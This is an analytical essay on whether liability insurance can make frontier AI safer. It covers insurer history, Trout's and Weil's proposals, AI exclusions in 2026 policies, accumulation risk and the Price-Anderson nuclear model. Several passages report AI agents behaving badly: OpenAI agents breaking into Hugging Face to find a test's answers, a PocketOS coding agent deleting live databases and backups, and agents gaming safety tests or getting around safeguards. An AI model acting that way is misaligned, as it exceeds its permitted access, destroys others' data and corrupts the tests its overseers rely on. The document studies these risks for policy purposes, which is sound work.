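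Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, also law professors, accept that insurers try to limit moral hazard but call most of this damage control. In the table, the rich company would have bought the monitor without any insurance. Full cover at a flat premium removes its reason to buy the monitor, and the discount restores it, so the insurer has repaired a problem that its own policy created. Abraham and Schwarcz think insurers seldom go further and reduce harm below what it would have been without insurance.

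Abraham and Schwarcz also doubt that insurers have enough reason to try to make their customers safer. Trout explains their worry that if an insurer pays to teach a customer safer methods, a rival can then offer that customer a lower premium without having paid for the lessons. The customer might also decide that it no longer needs cover. Abraham and Schwarcz don't count the deductible as a tool for changing conduct, since the customer is uninsured for that part of the loss. Trout replies that even a small deductible can change behaviour more than its size would suggest.

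A liability insurer may also save money without preventing any harm, because it pays only when its customer is legally responsible. Trout cites research on insurance against employees' discrimination claims, which found that insurers mostly coached employers on avoiding lawsuits rather than treating people better. Ben-Shahar and Logue note that a car insurer that pays for its own customer's injuries may welcome a heavy vehicle that protects the driver but is more dangerous to everyone else on the road. A liability insurer has to take those injuries to others into account.

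Even Abraham and Schwarcz accept that specialised insurers can be good at preventing losses. Trout admits that scholars on both sides, himself included, have mostly argued by adding examples.

### Electricity, anaesthesia and cars

As electric wiring spread in the 1890s, fire insurers had to pay when it burned buildings down. In 1894 they backed a testing laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories (UL), whose mark now appears on billions of products. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, argues that the laboratory earned its authority while it answered to insurers who paid for its mistakes. He doesn't estimate how many fires it prevented, so its history is better evidence that people trusted it than that it saved a particular number of lives.

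In the Closed Claims Project, American anaesthetists studied insurers' files on closed malpractice claims to find patterns in what had gone wrong. A single hospital might see a certain kind of accident only once in many years, but the combined files contained enough cases to learn from. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) say in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that the project helped cause a sharp fall in deaths and also made insurance easier to get.

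The claims research helped, but the files can't show how often anaesthesia killed people, because they leave out operations that went well and patients who never made a claim. Hospitals were also adopting better equipment for monitoring patients' oxygen and breathing. The project supported that change, so it is hard to separate the effect of its research from that of the equipment.

Car insurers fully fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crash-tests new cars and publishes ratings. According to Ben-Shahar and Logue, insurers' ratings are often stricter than the US government's and began long before the government rated how easily vehicles roll over. The ratings help buyers choose safer cars and push manufacturers to improve their designs. Insurers also lobbied for compulsory airbags.

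Car buyers care most about surviving a crash themselves, but the institute also rates how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians, who have no say in what other people drive. Almost every US state requires liability cover for cars, so insurers pay for many pedestrians' injuries and have a financial reason to prevent them. The pedestrian's situation is the closest parallel to that of a stranger harmed by an AI agent.

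In all three industries, insurers shared the cost of research or pooled their records. This avoids the problem Abraham and Schwarcz describe, because no insurer has to pay alone for knowledge that its rivals will use.

### Why cyber insurance disappointed

Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff treat cyber insurance as a warning in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI* (2025). As Trout summarises their research, cyber insurers have struggled to price differences in security between companies and rely heavily on facts that are easier to check, such as a company's size and industry. A company that improves its security may therefore get little or no discount, as in the flat-premium example.

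Schwarcz and Wolff also found that insurers hire lawyers who keep damaging information about an insured company's security confidential. This can reduce what the company owes, but it may stop others from learning how to prevent future attacks.

Cyber insurers have still made money. In 2017 the WannaCry attack caused insured losses of $60 million and the NotPetya attack $3 billion, yet the industry's claims that year came to only 32.4% of its premiums. Trout takes this as a sign that insurers priced the overall risk fairly well, since they usually aim for 40% to 60%. But it is little evidence that they made anyone safer, because an insurer can keep its premiums above its claims by charging more, even when the risk is high.

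Riedenstein (2025), in *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, credits nervous insurers with helping to make multi-factor authentication standard. That was a useful change, but she doesn't estimate how many break-ins multi-factor authentication prevented or how many companies would have adopted it anyway.

Cyber insurers had a harder task than the early fire insurers because hackers, unlike electrical faults, change their methods to get around new safeguards. A company that improves its defences may also send hackers to an easier target. AI insurers would face this problem with criminals who misuse a model, and perhaps with AI agents that find their own way around a safeguard.

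### When insurance reduces harm on balance

Trout's December 2025 paper tries to explain why insurers succeed in some industries and fail in others. He first asks how far a company's precautions fall short without insurance. If they are already adequate, insurance can only leave them unchanged or weaken them. A judgment-proof firm, such as the $10 million company in the table, has more room for improvement.

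For AI, he adds the problem of the winner's curse, known from auctions, where the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize's value. Similarly, the developer most willing to race towards powerful agents may be the one that most underestimates the danger. It would soon correct its estimate if small accidents were frequent, but it can't learn from a rare catastrophe in time.

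Trout then asks whether insurers are likely to do enough good to outweigh the moral hazard. People in the industry told him that policies with limits above roughly $100 million get disproportionate attention. Specialised insurers also do better. American Nuclear Insurers, for example, employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and adjusts its premiums based on the findings. Mutual insurers, which belong to their policyholders, have the strongest record of preventing losses.

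Liability law also affects how much insurers gain from preventing harm. If the victim has to prove carelessness, courts usually compare the defendant with the rest of its industry. An insurer that covers the whole industry might prefer to keep standards low, because research into a better safeguard could make all its customers look careless for not using it. Under strict liability, the insurer pays even if its customer followed the industry's usual practice, so preventing harm is a better investment.

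Insurers do badly with harms that take decades to appear. Asbestos exposure in the 1950s and 1960s led to huge claims long afterwards, when it was too late for higher premiums to change anyone's behaviour. Insurers also struggle with risks that nobody has imagined. They had not priced in terrorism on the scale of the attacks of 11 September 2001, and affordable terrorism cover largely disappeared afterwards.

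### Trout's verdict on frontier AI

Trout concludes that insurance could make frontier AI considerably safer but probably won't unless governments require the right kind. He compares two possible mandates and expects one of them to achieve little. It would make many AI companies buy around $100 million of cover for a wide range of harms and let insurers exclude catastrophes. He thinks insurers would then spread their attention over many customers and wait for claims data before trying to understand the risk.

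The largest developers could also meet such a rule with a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent company. The captive's managers work for the developer, so they have little reason to challenge it.

The narrower mandate that Trout prefers would require each frontier developer to insure against specified catastrophes, with a limit of perhaps $2 billion or more. The cover would have to come from a financially strong insurer, not from a captive that insures only the developer. With so much money at stake, the insurer would have to identify careless developers before they caused accidents.

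Insurers told Trout they might sell a few hundred million dollars of such cover for 6% to 10% of the limit each year. A $300 million policy would then cost $18 million to $30 million a year, while typical cyber cover, at 0.05% to 0.5% of the limit, would cost at most $1.5 million for the same amount. Trout expects ordinary insurers to refuse limits much above $500 million. He would therefore encourage developers to form their own mutual insurer, and threaten to make insurers form a joint pool if the developers didn't.

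He concedes that insurers may be unable to tell a careful frontier developer from a careless one. They could still require particular safeguards. They could also charge more for a larger business, which would discourage a developer from releasing its models too widely. But if the premium depended only on size, more careful testing would not lower it.

Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, one of several start-ups that help insurers price AI risk and provide dedicated cover, as he says in a blog post for the Institute for Law & AI. A mandate could greatly enlarge the company's market. The company did not fund the paper, which two research organisations supported. Still, some of his most important figures come from private conversations with insurers, so readers can't check them.

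### Insurers in place of paid auditors

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, wants to give insurers the job that the FRONTIER Act would give to federally licensed private inspectors. Weil objects that each developer would choose and pay its own inspector. An inspector that depended on repeat business would be tempted to go easy on its customers, and a developer could shop around for the most lenient inspector.

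He compares this with the credit-rating agencies before the financial crisis of 2008. Companies paid the agencies to rate the securities they issued, and could look for the agency that would give the best grade. Competition therefore rewarded generous ratings. The agencies might lose their reputation if an investment failed, but they did not have to repay the investors.

Supporters of private inspectors reply that the government can revoke an overly lenient inspector's licence, as the FRONTIER Act provides. An inspector also has a reputation to protect. Weil grants that the risk of losing either does some good but expects the pressure from paying customers to be stronger. Officials would also need enough expertise to overrule an inspector's technical judgement, and a lack of that expertise is one of the main reasons for using private inspectors.

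Supporters' favourite example is Underwriters Laboratories (UL), whose test results people still trust even though manufacturers now pay for the tests. Weil answers that a toaster's buyers are usually the people it might burn, so manufacturers want a mark that buyers can rely on. Strangers harmed by an AI agent don't have the influence over its developer that buyers have over a manufacturer.

Weil's alternative is to require developers to carry liability insurance and let the insurers verify that the developers are safe. An insurer could employ the same experts as an inspector, or hire an independent firm to do the tests. But for as long as the policy lasted, the insurer would stand to lose its own money if it had underestimated the risk. The government would set the minimum cover and check that the insurer could pay. Developers would remain liable for the harm they cause, whereas some proposals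 for private inspectors would shield certified developers from lawsuits.

This is an improvement on a paid auditor, but it doesn't entirely remove the conflict, because the developer would still choose its insurer and pay the premiums. Insurers sometimes charge too little to gain customers in a new market, and Trout mentions the suggestion that underwriters may underprice slow-developing risks because their successors will deal with the claims. An insurer also loses money only if someone makes a successful claim, and Hugging Face chose not to sue.

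Weil's most important concession concerns extreme risks. Suppose an insurer sells a frontier developer a $2 billion policy, and each year there is a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe that does $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the insurer's expected payout is only $200,000 because its payout is capped at $2 billion. If the premium were 6% of that limit, or $120 million, the expected payout for the catastrophe would be less than 0.2% of the premium. A safeguard that halved the risk would reduce expected harm by $50 million a year but save the insurer only $100,000.

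The insurer couldn't pay the full damages from a disaster of that size either, and Weil says that in this respect it has no more at stake than a paid auditor. He would therefore require insurers to disclose their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones. He would also keep public oversight of the dangers that premiums don't reflect. Officials would need technical expertise for this oversight, so his plan would reduce the government's need for AI experts but not end it.

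Weil also argues that many precautions against ordinary losses protect against catastrophes too. The Hugging Face breach involved weak safeguards and a failure to contain the agents, and the same failures could contribute to something far worse. The argument is plausible for monitoring and containment. It is weaker for precautions that matter only in extreme cases, such as not training a particular model, because requiring them would save the insurer little on ordinary claims.

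### Pricing a model that has no loss history

Insurers normally estimate future claims from past ones. Frontier AI has few past claims, and the models that caused them may no longer be in use. Weil replies that insurers have covered new risks before, including satellite launches before there was a record of failures and nuclear reactors before any had melted down. Insurers charge more when they know little about a risk. A developer could lower its premium by making its models easier to assess, so the extra charge would discourage secrecy.

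Trout and colleagues propose using AI models' test results as a partial substitute for claims history. An insurer, or a firm it trusts, would give an AI agent many realistic tasks, including attempts to trick it, and count the harmful failures. The insurer would then combine the failure rate with how much customers use the agent and what each failure would cost. The report's many contributors include Weil and people from insurers, OpenAI and Anthropic.

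Suppose an agent causes a harmful failure in 3 out of 100,000 test tasks. If customers give it a million similar tasks a year, the insurer should expect about 30 failures. At $20,000 each, they would cost $600,000 a year. If a new safeguard cut the rate to 1 in 100,000, the expected cost would fall to $200,000, and the insurer could offer a discount without waiting years for claims.

Rare failures are much harder to measure. If an agent completes *n* independent test tasks without a harmful failure, the insurer can be 95% confident only that the true failure rate is below about 3 divided by *n*. After 10,000 perfect tests, the rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, or 300 in a million. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the insurer would need about three million perfect tests. These tests cannot establish the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened, because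 nobody knows which tasks would set it off.

Test results also go out of date. Trout and colleagues note that the length of task an agent can complete on its own has been doubling about every four months. At that rate, an insurer that tested an agent on one-hour tasks before selling a one-year policy could be covering eight-hour tasks by the end of it, with many more chances for something to go wrong. They also find that agents' capabilities are improving faster than their reliability, and that the worst incidents are becoming more serious, from a chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022 to the wrongful death suits that families were bringing by 2025.

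Weil would keep yearly policies and have the insurer reassess the risk after a major change, such as a new frontier training run or the release of a model's weights. Small updates would stay under the existing policy. This seems workable if the developer has to report major changes before making them. If the developer reports them only at renewal, the insurer may cover a model for months without ever having tested it.

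A good test score is also poor evidence of safety if the agent can cheat. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a test, and an insurer that relied on such a test could charge less to insure a more dangerous model. The insurer would need test tasks that neither the developer nor its agents had seen. It would also need records of everything the agents did during the test to check how they earned their scores.

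## What AI insurance covers and excludes in 2026

An insurer has a reason to test a company's AI agents only if it would have to pay for the harm they cause. In 2026 that is often unclear, because most business policies don't mention AI and many insurers now have the option to exclude it. The policies written for AI have limits far below what a frontier developer could owe.

### Silent cover

A general liability policy pays when a business injures someone, damages their property or commits certain other wrongs, such as defamation. If a warehouse robot drops a crate on a visitor and the policy doesn't mention AI, the insurer will probably have to pay, just as it would if a careless worker had dropped the crate. This unstated coverage is called silent cover. The law firm Jones Day (2026) gives the similar example of an employer's existing policy against employment claims, which may pay if an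 AI hiring tool discriminates.

The broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of the AI risk that insurers cover falls under policies that don't mention AI (known as "silent" coverage), according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, which reprints a Wall Street Journal report. Aon earns money by arranging insurance, so it would gain if companies decided they needed policies that explicitly cover AI.

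An insurer that has not considered AI risk has not priced it, so it may charge the same premium to a firm that drafts letters with a chatbot and one whose AI agents move customers' money. Trout and colleagues, some of whom sell or arrange insurance, cite a survey in which nearly half the underwriters at Lloyd's of London, a large insurance marketplace, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In another survey, only one in five businesses said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The surveys put different questions to different groups, so the underwriters may be less mistaken than the comparison suggests.

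Silent cover may turn out not to apply when a loss occurs. In April 2026 a coding agent at the software company PocketOS deleted its live databases and their backups in nine seconds. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* explains that cyber policies are written for losses caused by an intruder. The PocketOS agent was using valid credentials, so the loss may not be covered.

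In a case like the Hugging Face breach, the victim could claim for the intrusion on its own cyber policy, if it had one. The developer would need a policy that covers a break-in by its own agents. If only the victim's policy paid, the victim would still bear the deductible and perhaps a higher premium the next year.

### CG 40 47 and CG 40 48

Much of the American market uses standard wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. In July 2025 ISO published optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could use from January 2026. Verisk's stated purpose was to let insurers "generally exclude this emerging exposure", according to Big “I”'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*.

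The forms define generative AI as a system trained on data "with the ability to create content or responses", including text, images, audio, video and code. "Responses" is broad enough that an insurer could argue it includes an agent's actions as well as a chatbot's answers.

A standard general liability policy has two main parts. Coverage A pays for bodily injury and property damage, and Coverage B pays for "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation and some copyright claims. Cohen Seglias' *New Generative AI Insurance Exclusion* explains that the exclusion form CG 40 47 removes AI claims from both parts. CG 40 48 removes them only from Coverage B, so the policy could still pay for a bodily injury involving AI. A third form, CG 35 08, applies to work a business has already finished.

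Both main forms would exclude claims like the one in a current lawsuit by Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company seeking more than $110 million from Google. The company alleges that Google's AI search summaries falsely described a lawsuit against it by the state's attorney general, and that cancelled contracts cost it $25 million in sales, according to aicentral's *The coverage gap*. The table shows how the forms would treat a similar claim against an ordinary business, along with some other losses.

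| Loss | No AI exclusion | With CG 40 48 | With CG 40 47 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot invents a lawsuit against another company | May pay | Excluded | Excluded |
| An AI-written installation guide causes a flood in a neighbour's flat | May pay | May pay | Excluded |
| An error in an AI-assisted drawing contributes to a collapse that injures a passer-by | May pay | May pay | Insurer may refuse |
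| An agent breaks into a stranger's server and copies data | Probably won't pay | Probably won't pay | Probably won't pay |

General liability policies usually don't treat electronic data as property, so someone hacked by an AI agent would probably get nothing from such a policy, even if it had no AI exclusion.

The drawing is an example from Gallagher's *What construction companies should know*. Gallagher, a broker, warns that the insurer may refuse to pay even if the contractor's staff checked and approved the drawing. CG 40 47 excludes claims "arising out of" generative AI, and that wording may apply even if AI contributed to only one step of a long job. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* contrasts this wording with exclusions of claims "for" a particular loss, which require a closer link.

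Some insurers have written their own, broader exclusions. WR Berkley proposed to bar claims tied to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, even in a product that merely incorporates it. Hamilton's exclusion, as quoted in Policyholder Pulse, applies to claims "in any way involving" generative AI. A business could lose cover under such a clause because an employee asked a chatbot one question.

### Where the figure of 2,369 comes from

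Bloomberg Law reports that insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies by mid-2026, but this misdescribes a count by Trades Coverage, an online insurance marketplace. According to Rosanes, in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, Trades Coverage found 4,078 state-level records up to 31 July, compared with none in mid-2025. Of these, 2,369 were already in force. They did not all concern general liability, since some were for umbrella policies, which add to the limits of other policies, or for professional errors cover.

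Both numbers count filing records rather than insurers or customers, so one insurer that files the same form in 30 states would presumably account for 30 records. A filing in force lets an insurer add the exclusion to its policies, but doesn't mean it has done so. AIG told the Illinois regulator it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions immediately, and a spokesman said the company adopts ISO's standard forms automatically.

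Trades Coverage looked only at "admitted" insurers, which must file their wording with state regulators, so other insurers may have added exclusions that its count leaves out. Fenwick, a law firm, notes that insurers can also narrow cover by changing a definition or adding a question to an application form, which a search for AI exclusions could miss.

Alana McMullin, a lawyer who defends clients in insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal (2026) that insurers are moving "very quickly" to limit their exposure. The filings support her, since an insurer is unlikely to ask regulators for a power it doesn't expect to use. But according to Bloomberg Law, the rollout has been limited so far, and policyholders should worry more about older exclusions, such as those for data or professional services, which insurers can also use against AI claims.

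### Cover on sale

Leading cyber insurers have confirmed that they cover some AI losses. Their new clauses treat a security failure caused by AI like any other security failure. They also cover payments that a fraudster obtains by using a deepfake, an AI-generated imitation of a real person. The engineering firm Arup lost $25.6 million after fraudsters used deepfakes of its employees' colleagues in a video call to request payments.

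A policy may pay much less for AI claims than its main limit. Infosecurity Magazine gives the example of a company with $5 million of cyber cover that could collect only $500,000 for an AI claim. With that cover, a company that lost $25.6 million, as Arup did, would recover less than 2% of it.

Munich Re, which mainly insures other insurers, sells a policy for errors by AI models with limits of up to $50 million. In March its subsidiary HSB launched AI liability insurance for small and medium businesses. It covers bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury, so it could replace much of the cover that CG 40 47 removes. However, Trades Coverage found no separate policy from an admitted insurer that would replace this cover for contractors.

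Two start-ups sell AI cover with the support of Lloyd's. One is Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, whose co-founder Rune Kvist used to work at Anthropic. The other is Testudo, a British company. Its head, George Lewin-Smith, told the Journal that the largest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover, but that cover on that scale "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Both start-ups benefit from the belief that AI firms are underinsured, but Munich Re's $50 million limit makes his claim plausible.

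QBE offers an unusual extension that pays fines under the EU's AI Act if the customer can show that it complied with the Act's governance rules. A company that complied with everything should rarely be fined, so the extension may be useful mainly when the company and the regulator disagree about what the Act requires.

Cowbell's policy, due on 1 January 2027, comes closer to covering agents that act on their own. It covers small and medium American businesses that use AI agents, and pays after an "AI Incident". According to National Law Review, this includes an agent exceeding its authority, acting without a required approval, exposing data or producing unsafe output. A company like PocketOS might therefore be able to claim without showing that anyone had broken into its systems.

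Cowbell will pay for some of the customer's own losses, such as those from misdirected payments, runaway model usage charges, and "LLMjacking", in which someone hijacks the customer's access to an AI model. It will also cover other people's claims for discrimination, copyright infringement, injury and property damage. How much the coverage helps those claimants will depend on the limit a small business can afford.

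Some AI policies also limit cover to a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose. A business that replaces its agent's model and forgets to tell the insurer may have no cover until the next renewal. Other policies exclude "black-box" systems that the customer can't explain. That could remove most of the cover for modern AI, since Anthropic concedes that developers "cannot fully control any given output or behavior".

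### Why 10,000 linked claims are worse than one large claim

The most thorough independent study of this market is *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence*, published on 16 September 2026 by RAND, a non-profit research organisation. It examined AI incidents, American lawsuits, state laws and policy wording filed by admitted insurers. Misinformation dominated the incidents, while the lawsuits were concentrated on intellectual property. An insurer therefore can't estimate its claims by counting incidents, because the subject of a false story may never sue, while a publisher with lawyers and a registered copyright probably will.

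RAND also identified five ways AI could cause accumulation losses across different kinds of insurance. These losses occur when one event produces claims on many policies at once. One faulty model might wipe one customer's data, give another's clients bad financial advice and lead a third to injure someone. An insurer that had limited its cyber business could then also face claims on its professional and general liability policies.

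Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. They add that losses could also accumulate through interactions between many agents, even if no single model is defective.

Kevin Kalinich of Aon, a contributor to their report, told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not 10,000 linked claims from an error by one AI provider. The link between the claims matters more than their number.

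Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim in a year. It expects 100 claims totaling $100 million. If it charges each customer $15,000, it collects $150 million. If the claims are independent, the yearly total has a standard deviation (a measure of how much it varies) of about $10 million, so the premiums will almost always cover the claims.

If all 10,000 customers use the same model, and it has a 1% chance each year of a failure that harms every one of them, the expected cost is still $100 million a year. But the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and owes $10 billion in the other, which is 25 times Kalinich's $400 million and almost 67 years of premiums. The standard deviation is now about $1 billion. When *n* identical policies all have losses together, the standard deviation is √*n* times what it would be if the losses were independent,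 or 100 times in this case.

To keep its promises, the insurer would need access to $10 billion at all times. If investors wanted an extra 5% a year for putting their money at risk, each customer's premium would have to rise from $15,000 to about $62,000. Many customers would decline to buy at that price, since each one's expected loss would still be only $10,000.

If the customers were spread evenly over three models, one model's failure would still cost $3.3 billion, or 22 years of the original premiums. Real failures would rarely harm every customer, so actual losses should fall somewhere between the independent and fully linked cases, but nobody has enough experience to know where.

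An insurer can protect itself by excluding such events, and some already exclude failures that hit many customers at once. Trout and colleagues recommend this exclusion for now when the failure begins with the company that supplied the model. They still think insurers could offer AI policies with limits in the billions by 2030 if the industry builds shared data, tests and standards. They would profit from that forecast, and even if it comes true, those limits may not apply to the failures that harm the most people at once.

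### The case for excluding AI and Marsh's objection

Insurers say they lack reliable data for predicting AI losses and fear the losses could be enormous, according to Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026). Both concerns are reasonable for an insurer that has thousands of silent policies and doesn't know how its customers use AI. AIG described generative AI to the Illinois regulator as a "wide-ranging technology" and said the potential for claims would probably grow.

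The Geneva Association, an insurance industry research group, tested generative AI against nine standard criteria of insurability. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that generative AI failed three and was under strain on five more. CSIS criticizes insurers for regulating AI by withdrawing from it when they could set standards for cover.

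In October 2026 Marsh, the world's largest insurance broker, took a similar view in a letter to leading insurers. Nick Studer, who runs its brokerage, called AI exclusions a "backward step" that would make cover less certain and cause more disputes. Marsh will advise clients to look elsewhere if their insurer imposes an exclusion. Marsh represents insurance buyers and is paid for arranging cover, so it has an obvious interest in opposing exclusions. It does admit in the letter that agents and autonomous decisions create "genuinely novel exposures".

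Studer is right about the broadest clauses. If nearly every business uses AI somewhere, an exclusion for anything "in any way involving" it could be disputed after almost any accident. But silent cover leads to disputes too, because a court has to decide how an old policy applies to a technology its drafters never considered. With a narrow exclusion, customers at least know what cover they need to buy elsewhere.

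Replacement cover is hard to find. Businesses could already buy separate cyber insurance when ISO dealt with cyber risk in its general liability forms. Trout and colleagues suggest that regulators set a date for insurers to end silent AI cover. If that date came before suitable policies were widely available, more people would be injured by companies that had no insurance to compensate them.

CSIS also argues that for many, perhaps most, American businesses, an activity they can't insure is effectively prohibited. That may be true of a contractor whose clients demand proof of insurance, but it isn't true of the frontier developers, which have continued to build more capable models without cover for the worst outcomes.

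### Anthropic's and OpenAI's own insurance

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic published its S-1, the filing an American company makes before offering shares to the public. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that no single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may have the capacity or expertise to cover the possible harm from a catastrophic AI incident. National Law Review reports that Anthropic also said it might be unable to buy cover for some AI liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all.

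Anthropic's warning about its insurance agrees with what insurers say, and the company has no commercial reason to exaggerate its lack of cover to potential investors. But the warning does not prove that insurers have turned Anthropic down. Companies that plan to sell shares usually list every risk they can think of, partly because investors can sue over concealed risks. In the sentences that CBS News and National Law Review quote, Anthropic does not say how much cover it has.

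Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, which was 30 times the limit of Munich Re's policy. The cost of insuring its directors and officers against lawsuits is rising. Anthropic has also given some uncapped indemnities, which are promises to pay another party's losses with no maximum. Insurance policies have limits, so Anthropic would have to pay any losses above them itself.

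Anthropic also warned that its "contractual protections and insurance may be insufficient", as quoted in International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. A contract can limit claims by the customer who signed it, but normally not claims by third parties.

Anthropic's own money would currently protect victims far better than any AI policy on sale. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi calculates from the filing that the company has $131 billion on hand. Munich Re's $50 million in coverage would add about 0.04% to that. But Zvi also puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, so the company may have spent the money by the time victims win a case.

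Less is public about OpenAI's insurance. According to Tufts Now, the Financial Times reported in 2025 that OpenAI could not buy as much cover for emerging AI risks as its lawsuits might require. In *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*, Criddle and Harris (2025) wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic both had ordinary business insurance and were considering using investors' money to settle large claims.

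Setting investors' money aside in this way is called self-insurance, though no risk passes to anyone else. It avoids moral hazard, but no outside underwriter examines the developer's safeguards first. The developer can spend the money on something else unless it gives up control of the fund.

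## Paying for losses larger than private insurance can bear

A frontier developer can't buy enough insurance to cover a disaster, and it may have spent its own money by the time victims win in court. American electric companies faced a similar problem in the 1950s. They were largely unwilling to build nuclear plants without affordable insurance, and insurers had no record of reactor accidents to base prices on. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which created a coverage tower, a stack of funds in which each layer pays only when the one below it runs out. Several proposals for AI borrow from the act.

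### The layers of the Price-Anderson tower

The bottom layer is ordinary private insurance. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, each reactor site has $500 million of liability cover. The only seller is American Nuclear Insurers, the pool of insurance companies whose engineers inspect the plants. In 2025 the average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million, or 0.22% of the limit. At the rates of 6% to 10% that insurers mentioned to Trout for frontier AI, $500 million of cover would cost $30 million to $50 million a year.

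The second layer is money that operators pay only after an accident. If the damage exceeds $500 million, every operator in the country owes a share of the excess, up to about $158 million for each of its reactors. With 95 reactors in the scheme, this layer can provide about $15 billion. If a court finds that claims may exceed that amount, operators owe up to 5% more, or about $7.9 million per reactor.

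Once these layers have paid out about $16.3 billion, the industry owes nothing more. Congress has committed only to deciding whether victims need more relief, and the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) notes that the act does not specify where the money would come from. Trout and colleagues therefore overstate what the law guarantees when they describe a third layer paid by the government.

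In return for the cap, the reactor's owner accepts all liability to the public, even if a supplier's faulty part caused the accident. After a severe release of radiation, the owner must also give up most of its legal defences. Neighbours depend heavily on these rules because American property insurance excludes nuclear accidents.

### A $40 billion accident

The table shows who would pay if an accident at one reactor did $40 billion of damage to the public.

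| Source of money | Payment | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance for the site | $0.50 billion | $0.50 billion |
| 95 reactors at about $158 million each | $15.01 billion | $15.51 billion |
| 5% surcharge on those payments | $0.75 billion | $16.26 billion |
| Nobody, unless Congress acts | $23.74 billion | $40 billion |

The tower would cover about 41 cents of each dollar of harm. An international convention might add around $57 million, too little to change that figure.

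Most of the money would also arrive slowly. The law limits operators' payments to $24.7 million per reactor each year to protect their finances, so collecting the full $158 million would take more than six years. In the first year, the two layers could supply only about $2.8 billion, or 7% of the damage.

Every operator would owe the same amount per reactor, including the one that caused the accident, so each has a reason to worry about safety at the others' plants. If the operator that caused the accident owned a single reactor, its share would be about 1% of the tower, although it would probably lose the reactor too.

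The second layer covers only reactors that generate at least 100 megawatts. The company NuScale has designed a plant with up to six 77-megawatt reactors. Together they could generate 462 megawatts, but the whole plant would need at most $74 million of liability insurance. The federal government would pay for any further damage, up to a total of $560 million. An AI scheme that applied only to models above a certain size could leave a similar gap for a developer that ran many smaller models together.

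### What Three Mile Island cost the insurers

The largest set of claims so far followed the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979. Private insurers had $140 million of cover available, and money was ready for pregnant women and families with young children by the time the state's governor advised them to leave the area. Adjusters advanced evacuated families money for living expenses and asked them to return what they didn't spend. The families sent back several thousand dollars.

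The insurers also reimbursed more than 600 people and families for lost wages, and later settled a class action over residents' economic losses. The litigation ended in 2003, 24 years after the accident. In all, the insurers paid about $71 million, including legal costs.

This is good evidence that the first layer can get money to people quickly. The second layer is untested because no accident has done enough damage to reach it. Nobody knows how readily the owners of 95 reactors would pay for a disaster at someone else's plant, especially if the public then wanted to close their own plants.

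### Is the cap a subsidy?

Critics of the act call the cap an unjustified subsidy, because nuclear companies don't have to insure against the full cost of the worst accidents. Supporters reply that victims get an assured source of compensation at little cost to taxpayers, and perhaps faster than they would through ordinary lawsuits.

Suppose a company worth $10 billion owns one reactor, which causes the $40 billion accident. Without the act, the victims could collect at most $10.5 billion from the company and its insurer. With it, they can collect $16.3 billion, but the company's bill falls from $10 billion to about $0.17 billion plus the loss of its reactor. The act therefore compensates victims more fully but gives the company less reason to prevent accidents. If the company were worth $30 billion, the victims would collect more without the act, provided they could sue for everything the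 company owned.

The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan involved three reactors and has caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public, according to media reports cited by the Congressional Research Service. The American liability limit for a similar accident would be $47.8 billion, because the second layer applies separately to each reactor. That would leave more than $42 billion in damage above the limit for Congress to consider.

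The cap is easier to defend for nuclear power because the industry also has a strict regulator. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) objects to copying the cap for AI mainly because regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, but nobody knows how to make an arbitrarily capable AI system safe. He therefore wants AI developers to bear the risk of the worst accidents, themselves or through insurers, so that they have a reason to learn how to make their systems safe.

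### Limited liability with compulsory insurance

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) adapts the nuclear rules for what it calls Critical AI Occurrences, events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. The developer's liability would be strict. It would also be exclusive, meaning victims could sue only the developer and not, for example, a company that used the model. Insurers could then commit more money to the developer's policy, because they would not have to reserve some for claims against everyone else involved.

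Trout would require developers to carry insurance and cap their liability well above what they could pay. He thinks a cap much above $200 billion would make a developer less active but no more careful. He also argues that premiums would be prohibitive without a cap, and that AI's benefits to others justify keeping insurance affordable.

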